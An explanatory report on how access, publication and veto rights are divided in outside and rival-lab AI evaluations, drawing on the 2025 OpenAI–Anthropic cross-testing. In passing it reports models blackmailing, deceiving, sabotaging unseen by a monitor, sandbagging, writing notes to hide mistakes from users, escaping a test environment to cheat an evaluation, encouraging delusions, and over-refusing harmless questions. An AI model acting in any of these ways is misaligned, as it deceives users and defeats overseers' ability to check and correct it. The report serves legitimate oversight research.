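# Access and Veto Rights in Joint AI Evaluations and Audits

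## The parties, the arrangements and the rights they divide

An AI developer that lets a competitor test one of its models has to decide what the competitor may see, what it may keep after the testing, and what it may publish. OpenAI and Anthropic faced these choices in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models.

Access and veto rights are the terms that settle such questions. They apply equally when the tester is a hired firm, a nonprofit or a government office. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on the most advanced ("frontier") developers, observe that companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose wording rarely becomes public. The wording affects how far anyone can rely on the findings and whether a developer agrees to the testing, since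 it is usually free to refuse.

### Evaluations, audits and the means of access

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the tester gives the model a series of questions or staged situations and studies the responses. One evaluation might measure how much a model knows about hacking. Another might test what the model does when it is in charge of an imaginary city's water supply and executives overrule it. Anthropic's researchers ran this scenario on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

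An audit is a check of a developer's claims and practices against evidence, and the evidence includes documents and staff as well as models. Suppose a developer states that a monitoring system watches every AI agent at work inside the company. An evaluator could try to slip something past the monitor. An auditor would also want the logs, and a conversation with the engineers about how often they turn the thing off. (Usage varies. Brundage and colleagues stretch "evaluation" to cover the study of organisations as well as models.)

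Most outside testing goes through an application programming interface, or API, which lets other people's software send requests to a model and receive its replies while the model stays on the developer's computers. A tester with API access can ask anything and record every answer, but it learns little about how the developer trained the model, and what it tests differs somewhat from the product the public uses. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, warn that many of their API results would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can include extra instructions and safety filters. A developer can also relax some of its model-external safeguards, which are filters and monitors around the model rather than behaviour trained into it, so that they do not interrupt the test.

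A model checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. An evaluator with several checkpoints can look for when a worrying behavior first appeared, which is impossible with only the finished model. Late in 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups and offered them checkpoints where their work called for it, along with source code, training data and discussions with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

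Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can change how a tester interprets a result. OpenAI (2025) gave an example from its tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which had a password to protect. The model recognised a request as an attack, explained that it would not comply, and revealed the password anyway. A tester who saw only the final answer would have recorded a leak and might have wrongly concluded that the model had not noticed the attack. A developer may still keep the reasoning private, because it shows competitors a good deal about how the model works.

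The last arrangement is the non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which someone who receives confidential information promises not to pass it on. Its terms can also restrict what an evaluator publishes about its findings. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported on a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, the agreement can work like a power to block the report.

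### Four forms of arrangement

In reciprocal testing, two developers each test the other's models. The testers are experts who build such systems themselves, and each company has a reason to behave decently because the other has access to its model too. The drawback is that a developer's closest competitor is the party best placed to profit from its secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic later discussed a legally binding version of their 2025 exercise and came close to a deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

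An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests or audits one or more developers. The best-known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and in October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI on its *Updates* page. An evaluator with several clients can compare them and pass good practice from one to another, but it also holds the secrets of several competitors.

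Some outside evaluators are now embedded in AI companies, with access close to an employee's. They can examine a model during training rather than only shortly before release. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to do this work and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

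Several developers could move testing to a jointly owned facility, with each contributing money, computing power or staff. No single company would then employ the testers. The owners would have to agree on voting rules, and some rules would let one owner stop a test that all the others wanted. No frontier developers seem to be running such a facility.

The two most active government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with their developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Unlike other testers, a government can change the law, and no contract can remove that power. A developer that declines a voluntary test therefore has to consider what the government might require instead.

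### The rights on the table

Whichever form the parties choose, they have to allocate the same seven rights. When they don't mention a right, it generally stays with the model's owner.

| Right | What it settles | Who usually holds it | What the holder can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Which models, data, documents and staff the tester can reach, and for how long | The tested developer | Any test that depends on the withheld material or on more time |
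| Retention and use of data | What each side may keep from the testing, and for what purpose | Each side over its own data, by way of the other's promise | Copying of the model from its answers; training on the tester's questions |
| Selection | Who does the testing | The tested developer, except where a government does the testing itself | Scrutiny by an evaluator the developer distrusts or dislikes |
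| Publication | What the public learns, and when | Varies most: the evaluator, the developer, or the two jointly | The whole report (publication veto) or listed details in it (redaction right) |
| Release | Whether and when the model goes into use | The developer, subject to whatever powers the law gives a government | Use of the model by customers or by the developer's own staff |
| Funding | Who pays for people and computing | Often the tested developer; sometimes donors or a government | Work the budget does not cover, including next year's |
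| Exit | When a party may walk away | Usually both sides | Completion of the study |

The data row covers data held by both parties. A tester may finish with thousands of the model's answers, which it could use for distillation, meaning training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The developer's computers have processed every question the tester asked, and if the developer trains its next model on those questions, that model will score well because it has already seen the test. Promises of non-retention address both risks on paper, but checking that the other party has deleted the data is harder than obtaining its promise. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the pact the two companies discussed included such a promise from each side.

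A company that funds its evaluator gradually gains some control over it, even without making threats, because the evaluator knows who will decide on the next contract. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work and has itself said that pooled or government money would be better.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on information from several companies, any of which could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. The right to withdraw gives a company some influence over a report even if it has no right to approve the text, because the evaluator would rather word a finding cautiously than lose a participant. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has ever softened a finding.

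### Three vetoes

Three of the seven rights include a power to say no outright, and public argument about "independent" evaluation tends to run them together.

A developer exercises the selection right before any evidence exists. If it turns an evaluator away, it has no findings to suppress and will rarely have to explain itself. A publication veto applies to existing findings, usually through a clause that requires the developer's approval before they are published. A release veto stops or delays the release of the model, not the report.

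Different parties can hold these powers. Under the terms that Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but Anthropic chose METR. An evaluator that is completely free to publish may have no say over release. In NPR's account, the testing informs the developer's decision. Conversely, a government could have the legal power to hold back a model but fully intend to keep its test results secret.

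One veto can also substitute for another. A developer that gives up control over publication but keeps control over selection still has leverage over any evaluator that hopes to be selected again. METR has disclosed a similar pressure. It takes donations rather than company fees, but it relies on the companies for non-public models and free computing, and NPR quotes its disclosure that this reliance "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." A reader who checks only for a publication veto will miss this incentive, though the disclosure falls well short of evidence that METR has softened its findings.

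A redaction right is weaker than a publication veto. It lets the developer remove listed kinds of information, such as details of how it trains its models, but not stop publication of the rest of the report. A right to see the draft is weaker still. Participants in the *Frontier Risk Report* received the draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR told them explicitly that this was notice and not a request for approval. METR still made small edits in response to their comments.

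### What each side wants from the bargain

The tested developer's most immediate worry is leaks. Reuters found that AI companies were concerned that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and were discussing remedies such as having employees observe the evaluators at work or barring an evaluator from serving two developers at once. The second remedy would prevent the comparisons that make a shared evaluator useful. Evaluators also take precautions. METR, in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public down to information that only a small group inside METR may see. The worry is still reasonable, because in August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed that they reached nothing sensitive.

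Copying is a separate concern from leaking because a rival can copy from a model's ordinary answers without seeing any secret documents. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models soon after the 2025 tests, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes.

A frank outside report on an incident can also embarrass a company and expose it to legal liability. Embarrassment becomes more expensive as companies prepare to sell shares to the public. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counts as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and a report on such an incident would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Evaluators may be drawn in too. The newsletter AI Central wrote in *Incumbent Advantage* that the Federal Trade Commission planned to compel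 testimony from METR, an evaluator, as well as from the developers. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can help a company in court by documenting that it took reasonable care, and can win over business customers who would otherwise hesitate. The harm and the benefit are both plausible. Which is larger probably depends on what the auditor finds, and the company has to sign the agreement before it knows that.

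On the other side, the tester and the public need enough access for a reassuring result to be informative. If an evaluator sees no sign of deception after a few days on a public API, the model may be honest, or the evaluator may have lacked the time and the access to the model's written reasoning needed to detect deception. Independence matters because readers cannot repeat the work and have to trust whoever did it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. Good terms do not ensure that the tests themselves are good. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers obtained them.

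A contract can't easily give developers and evaluators what they each need, because they often have competing interests in the same documents. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For instance, evidence about how fast a company's AI is speeding up its own research bears directly on the danger and would also help a competitor catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of this conflict. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Readers therefore got a judgement they could not check and a description of what was missing, which is much more useful than nothing but much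 less useful than the evidence.

The division of rights depends largely on which party can walk away, and at present that is the developer. Six companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but AI Central pointed out that the accord named no auditors and set no penalties. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation but doesn't require it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, reported that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted,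 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

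## Rival developers testing each other's models

Most of what outsiders know about reciprocal testing comes from an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in June and early July 2025. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside its models for the tests. They exchanged results before publishing separate reports on 27 August. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but the terms of the exercise affected the findings in ways that would probably recur if it were repeated.

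### What each company tested

Anthropic picked four OpenAI models: the general-purpose GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and o3 and o4-mini, which reasoned before answering. It ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. It wanted to know what the models might try to do in difficult, high-stakes situations, so it invented such situations and did not estimate how often they arise in practice.

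An automated auditor did much of the testing. Bowman and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4, trained to answer every request, play the user in long conversations with the model under test. It worked from 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to set up, and could invent files and computer systems during the conversation. A regular Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, nearly always with the tested model's identity hidden. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. They depend heavily on which situations the 250 instructions covered, so only clear gaps between models are informative.

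GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. When the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) encouraged cooperation, they helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make bombs and plan attacks on sporting events. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but took more persuading, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. Anthropic also ran a second auditor, which chose its own lines of attack, 50 times on each model. In those runs o3 did no better than the Claude models, so its good results depended partly on the testing method.

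Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the more alarming conversations, a model first pushed back against a simulated user's apparent delusions, then began encouraging them after a few turns. Anthropic saw this most often in GPT-4.1 and its own Claude Opus 4. But o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In separate scenarios that gave models a motive for blackmail, o3 blackmailed 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for those two models, so their rates are not fairly comparable with those of the other models.

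OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas, starting with whether they kept to their instructions under pressure. Both got perfect scores at guarding a password, as did o3. They slightly outperformed o3 when a user tried to talk them out of following the system prompt. But human testers had originally developed those attacks against OpenAI's own models, and attacks tuned to one company's models can easily miss weaknesses in another's, so this result probably makes Claude look better than it is.

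The sharpest contrast was in hallucination, which means stating invented facts as true. With web search turned off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they gave few false answers but also few useful ones. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, along with more wrong ones. On a second set of factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. The two companies seem to have made different choices about when a model should guess. Because the Claude models refused so often, their error rate alone would make them look more knowledgeable than they were.

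OpenAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training, and ran 13 scenarios that tempted a model to scheme. In one of these, the model could obtain a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and then faced a situation in which using it would help. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models on average. It had designed the scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, and Anthropic thanked Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn in its acknowledgements for helping to arrange the whole exercise.

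### How the terms shaped the findings

Both companies tested over a public API, but the APIs gave them different evidence. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning text. OpenAI could quote passages of Claude's reasoning in its report and compare them with o3's. It noticed that o3 usually stated openly that it was about to lie, while Claude Opus 4 often avoided the language of deception even as it deceived. This difference matters if evaluators plan to catch deception by reading a model's reasoning. A contract that promises "API access" therefore covers only what each company's API exposes.

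Some gaps in coverage came from the tester's own tools. Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it wanted to use its internal tools with as few changes as possible, and they did not work with the API that served the model. OpenAI had not refused anything, but readers still got no results for o3-pro.

Anthropic's set-up also put the models it did test at a disadvantage. Many scenarios let a model use tools, for example to read a file or send an email. OpenAI's API has a dedicated mechanism for this, but Bowman and colleagues used a text-only format built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with it in about 6% of all transcripts, typically by writing that they were using a tool and then ending their turn without using it. Anthropic thinks this made little difference to the results on misuse and sycophancy. It matters more for the complicated scenarios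 about deception and self-preservation, for which Anthropic published no scores.

The problem is clearest in a sabotage test, where a model had to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, which on its own would make Claude look more dangerous. But Anthropic's tools discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between turns, and Anthropic attributed most of the difference to such shortcomings. A tester could easily mistake a model that is badly connected to the test tools for a harmless one. An OpenAI engineer on call might have fixed the connection quickly, so a right to technical help may be as useful to a tester as access to another model.

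Restricting the exercise to public models made it easier to agree to but less useful. Anthropic found some reassurance in the models having been in use for a while without major surprises, but this also meant that nobody was going to delay a launch over the findings. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, after the testing but before the reports were published, so it could respond to several of the criticisms by saying that GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic made a similar point about its newer Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company had tested the other's new model, so readers could not use the exercise to check these claims.

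Anthropic said the companies exchanged results in advance to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. This seems sensible, since there were many ways to misconfigure a competitor's model. The exchange also let each company object before publication, and outsiders can't tell whether any finding changed as a result.

### Two verdicts and a cut-off

The companies had different opinions of the format. Bowman and colleagues were glad to have done it but expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They had difficulty with the logistics and with their lack of experience with another company's models. They thought that publishing test materials for anybody to run would scale better. OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run and called it critical that AI labs keep holding each other accountable. It wanted more standard tooling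 and said government testers such as CAISI were well placed to help with that.

Part of the disagreement may reflect the different work each side did. Much of OpenAI's work was replaying existing sets of prompts and grading the replies, while Anthropic ran long improvised conversations through tools that kept breaking.

There is less evidence that either company learned something it had missed than their warm language suggests. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic's more unusual tests, on whistleblowing and on quasi-spiritual talk in very long conversations, covered topics that OpenAI's did not, but OpenAI valued them mostly as extra confirmation. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models but gave little detail. The exercise showed that a competitor can publicly confirm a developer's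 known problems, which has some value, but it gave much weaker support to the idea that competitors find what internal testers overlook.

At the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off API access for a different team at OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI responded that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing.

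The two accounts are hard to reconcile from outside, because a request to a model looks much the same whether the sender is testing a rival's product or using it to build a competing one. The companies still published their reports together a few weeks later, despite the dispute. But it showed that the arrangement depended only on ordinary commercial access, which either company could cut off by itself. If Anthropic had cut off the testing team in June, there might have been no OpenAI report.

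### The draft agreement of 2026

A binding contract, like the one the companies discussed in 2026, could remove some of that fragility. The Information first reported the talks on 21 September. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, which gives the fullest retelling, the two companies and their lawyers worked early in the year on finalising the pact, which would give each side API access to the other's commercial models alongside the promises of non-retention. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, adds that the draft excluded unreleased models.

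Accounts differ on what happened next. The Information's headline says, in the past tense, that the companies neared a deal. SBS cites a person familiar with the talks who did not know whether the companies had concluded the pact before OpenAI's security incident in July, and both companies declined to comment. Rai describes them as still negotiating, with details that might change, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* also uses the present tense. Three days after the original story, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal was off, citing a podcast's summary of the reporting, which said the companies had abandoned it for unknown reasons.

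These accounts all seem to derive from the same article, so they are not independent evidence. The versions in which talks are still under way look like loose paraphrase, and they fit poorly with a report that lawyers were at work months earlier. "Abandoned" could well be right, but it comes third-hand. The safest reading is that the contract reached the lawyers and that nobody has publicly confirmed it was signed.

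Cooperation may have continued in some form, but later news doesn't seem to have settled the matter. In mid-September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) presents this as an agreement, but InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) notes that Lehane gave no details of the work. It might include reciprocal testing, or it might be a series of meetings.

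In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. The incident made the draft pact newsworthy, but the pact would not have covered it even if the companies had signed. The draft was limited to commercial models, and SBS describes the model responsible as unreleased, so Anthropic would have had no right to test it.

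### Whether a tester who keeps nothing can defend a finding

Non-retention is the least examined term in the draft. Suppose Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model had helped plan an attack in 12% of conversations, and OpenAI replied that the scoring was wrong. If Anthropic had already deleted the conversations, its only evidence would be its own spreadsheet.

In 2025, OpenAI's main jailbreak test of Claude disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways and used an automated grader to score the replies. Claude scored below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff reviewed a large selection of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to score blunt refusals correctly but count polite redirections as compliance. In one case, a simulated landlord asked for help discriminating against tenants while appearing to obey the law. Claude Opus 4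 answered with advice on screening every applicant by the same criteria, and the grader marked this as a failure.

OpenAI could correct the mistake only because it still had the answers. If it had deleted them after scoring, it would have understated Claude's safety, and Anthropic could not have shown why. A deletion rule that protects a company's data can therefore also prevent the company from proving that a result is wrong.

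Running the test again is only a partial substitute. Models answer with some randomness, so the measured rate varies from one batch of runs to the next. If a model schemes in 10% of runs on average, a batch of 100 will usually give a figure between 4% and 16%, so a rerun that produced 5% would neither confirm nor refute an original 12%. The tester would also need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards relaxed, from a company that now has a reason not to help.

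The tested developer could keep its own logs of the exchange, but then the only copy of the evidence would belong to the company that disputes it. If that company had also promised to delete the tester's questions, there might be no usable copy. Press accounts of the draft don't define "data", so it is unclear whether the word covered the models' answers or just confidential material a tester might come across.

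This problem is fairly easy to solve. The contract could let the tester keep transcripts until some months after publication, or have both sides lodge a sealed copy with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute. A simpler option is for the tester to keep a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short code that changes if anybody alters the text. The tester could then delete the transcript and still check whether logs the developer later produced were genuine. No published account of the draft mentions any such measure. Without one, a tester that keeps nothing can defend its method but not a particular disputed result.

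### Musk's proposal for review before release

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wants rival developers to test each other's models before release. In the version he gave in July 2026, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, competitors would get a week or two of early access, and the government would step in only if one of them flagged a problem that the developer was not addressing. This would go well beyond existing cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not xAI, share information about threats and vulnerabilities but not unreleased models.

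Musk returned to the idea in September at the All-In Summit, a business conference. He mainly objected that a developer testing its own models is "grading your own homework" (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*). According to *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* by 李, who published a Chinese transcript, Musk compared this to proofreading, where authors gradually stop seeing their own mistakes. He also worried that developers tune their models to pass familiar tests without making them any safer.

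Simple arithmetic partly supports Musk. Suppose that each of five rivals has a 30% chance of spotting a given flaw, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But if they all run the same tests, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the figure drops back towards 30%. The benefit therefore depends on whose tests they use, and accounts of Musk's plan differ on this. Abdullahi describes a shared set of evaluations, while in the transcript each company brings its own. The second version is clearly better for finding blind spots. Musk also suggested making the testing tools open source, which would let smaller companies take part but would also let every developer see the tests in advance.

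The time allowed also looks short. A week or two is five to ten working days, and the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. Anthropic and OpenAI's tests in 2025 ran through June and into July, on models that were already on sale.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports his view that coordination between labs would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Both Suleyman and Musk have interests at stake. Musk's company would get an early look at its competitors' best work. Microsoft, by Ehsan's account, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic, so it has a financial stake in both of the most likely partners. These interests don't make the idea wrong, but they make the two men's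 endorsement weak evidence that it would work.

### Distillation

In the transcript that 李 published, Musk responds to the worry about distillation. He says all the testing would leave logs, and any attempt to copy a model should be easy to see in them.

Musk's reliance on logs is probably too optimistic. Thorough safety testing and distillation both consist of thousands of long automated conversations on varied subjects. A developer could use its logs to catch a tester who asked for a hundred times more answers than the job required, but not to find out what a tester did with a reasonable number of them. Relying on logs may also conflict with the draft agreement, because a developer that promises to delete the tester's data may have to delete the logs too.

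For models already on sale, though, the objection seems overstated. The conversations behind Anthropic's misuse scores contain around 26,000 replies from the tested side, if the auditor and the tested model took equal turns. That is little data for training a general-purpose model, although it might help with a narrow skill. A competitor willing to break the terms of service could buy far more replies through an ordinary account. An official tester also gets replies with some safeguards relaxed. Some of these contain instructions for weapons, which may be a better reason for deletion than the risk of copying.

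Early access is more sensitive. A competitor that studied an unreleased model for two weeks would learn what it could do, where it failed and roughly how far ahead it was, and could adjust its own plans before the launch. Ehsan points out that companies normally protect such knowledge as trade secrets. Logs and deletion would do little to protect it, because the testers would remember what they had learned.

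### Liability after a warning

Musk regards legal liability as part of the appeal of testing by rivals. He said a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag and harm followed. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), rivals could publicize flaws that the developer had left unfixed, and the prospect of civil or criminal claims would make their warnings harder to ignore.

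Ehsan uses the same point to argue against the proposal. A written warning proves that the company knew about the risk. The first developer to join a voluntary scheme starts to build up this proof, while one that stays out has none, so a cautious lawyer would advise staying out. Ehsan concludes that the arrangement almost certainly can't remain voluntary.

Both can be right, because they are describing different decisions. Fear of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to join, but once it has joined, the same fear gives it a reason to fix what its rivals find. Ehsan overstates the contrast a little, since a developer's own staff also write down the problems they find, and a court can demand those documents too. But a company has more control over how its own staff phrase things, and would struggle to dismiss a competitor with comparable expertise as uninformed. This may help explain the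 response so far. Musk said in September that xAI's rivals had not accepted the plan, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

Musk's account also leaves out the possibility of false alarms. A competitor gains when a launch is delayed, and under his plan it could cause a delay by announcing a concern that takes a month to rule out. The developer would formally remain free to release the model, but its lawyers might not let it. Rivals would then have something close to an unwritten veto over releases. Requiring testers to hand over the transcripts behind any public warning would discourage deliberate false alarms, which is another reason not to delete the transcripts early.

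### Mutual leniency

The opposite worry is that rivals would go easy on each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could end up certifying each other's models, which would make it harder for newcomers to compete while doing little to improve safety. Each company would have an incentive to be lenient because its partner would soon be writing about it too.

The 2025 reports are some evidence of good faith. Anthropic published an account of GPT-4.1 recommending risky, high-fee investments for a 68-year-old widow, but reported that o3 had done as well as or better than its own models overall. OpenAI highlighted Claude's refusals and then corrected a grading error in Claude's favour. However, both companies were describing models that they or their partner had already improved on or replaced, and this first exercise attracted a lot of favourable attention, so candour carried little risk. Honest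 reporting about a rival's unreleased flagship, by a company whose own flagship was due for review the following month, would be a harder test.

Two companies can collude fairly easily, but collusion should be harder among the five American and three or four Chinese developers on Musk's list, because any one of them could break the agreement. Musk compares his plan to the ratings that the American film industry adopted to keep government censors away. The comparison is imperfect because a standing board rates the films, not competing studios.

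A larger group would still consist of companies that are already ahead. InfoCom reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has objected that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could let those labs set the rules for everybody else. Lawyers have also warned that coordination among the big labs could break American competition law. Admitting smaller developers as testers would partly answer Gomez's objection, but it would also let more companies see each model before its release.

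## What the tester is allowed to see

By default, OpenAI lets outside testers use models that are meant for the public or ready for use. It gives them more access when an evaluation needs it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes what the testers of GPT-5 received. The extra access can range from a model with a filter switched off to an interview with an engineer. Each addition lets the tester rule out another explanation for a reassuring result, but also exposes more of the developer's business. A contract can allow some kinds of access and not others, for example interviews but not fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on the tester's own examples.

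### From the public API to the helpful-only model

A tester using the public API can find out what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. The tester learns little from a refusal, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. The developer risks little beyond the copying that any customer could attempt. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a US government report, notes that an API helps protect both trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse.

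Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the tester also needs to protect its questions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said it offered non-retention on request, but that this was not always technically possible before a model's release.

Relaxing the safeguards outside the model shows how much of the apparent safety came from filters, but the model's own training to refuse still hides part of what it can do. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recommends giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will have, because if evaluators then fail to draw out a dangerous ability, that is stronger evidence that users will fail too. The extra access makes sense because users far outnumber testers and have much longer to try. However, the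 developer has to accept that a thief could do more harm with a tester's account than with a customer's.

A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests, so the tester can measure what it is able to do. OpenAI let groups working on cybersecurity and biology test models both with and without safeguards. It also invited a panel of experts to test a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they devised themselves. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. This method picks up practical details that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the novice scores are experts' guesses. A helpful-only model is also a poor guide to how the finished product behaves, and leaking it would be worse than leaking almost any other version.

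### Reasoning, checkpoints and fine-tuning

Even a helpful-only model can sandbag, meaning it deliberately does badly when it detects a test. OpenAI therefore let several groups read the models' written reasoning, and says this enabled them to identify sandbagging or scheming they might otherwise have missed. A suspicious passage is strong evidence, but the lack of one is less conclusive because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. The developer mainly worries about distillation, because a rival can learn more from the reasoning than from the answer alone.

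Checkpoints let a tester catch behaviour that later training removed or covered up. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a case OpenAI published, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, started writing notes that told later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. To find out why such a habit appeared, the tester also needs the training data and the rewards, which are the scores that make some behaviours more likely than others. By giving this access, the developer reveals how capable its next model is and perhaps when it will be ready.

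Fine-tuning addresses a different worry, that a model without some ability could acquire it with little extra training. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or somebody steals them, because whoever has the weights can train the safeguards away. If the tester tries to train in an ability and fails, the model may be incapable of it, or the tester may have trained it badly or with too little computing power. The developer often has to supply that computing power, and ends up hosting a more dangerous version of its own model.

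### Checking the work instead of repeating it

OpenAI faced the budget problem in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model with public weights. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model to reach what OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines as "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. It argued that few organisations outside the major AI labs had the infrastructure and expertise to run such experiments.

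Over several weeks, OpenAI gave the assessors records of test runs and details of the fine-tuning, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response and published which suggestions it had adopted, with reasons for rejecting the rest.

A review like this can show that an experiment was too weak to support its conclusion, which the assessors would not learn by repeating it. But the assessors relied on OpenAI for the evidence and would have had trouble noticing if it had left out a run. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the work after gpt-oss was released, though by then OpenAI could no longer take the weights back. Outsiders would never be able to repeat the work on a closed model.

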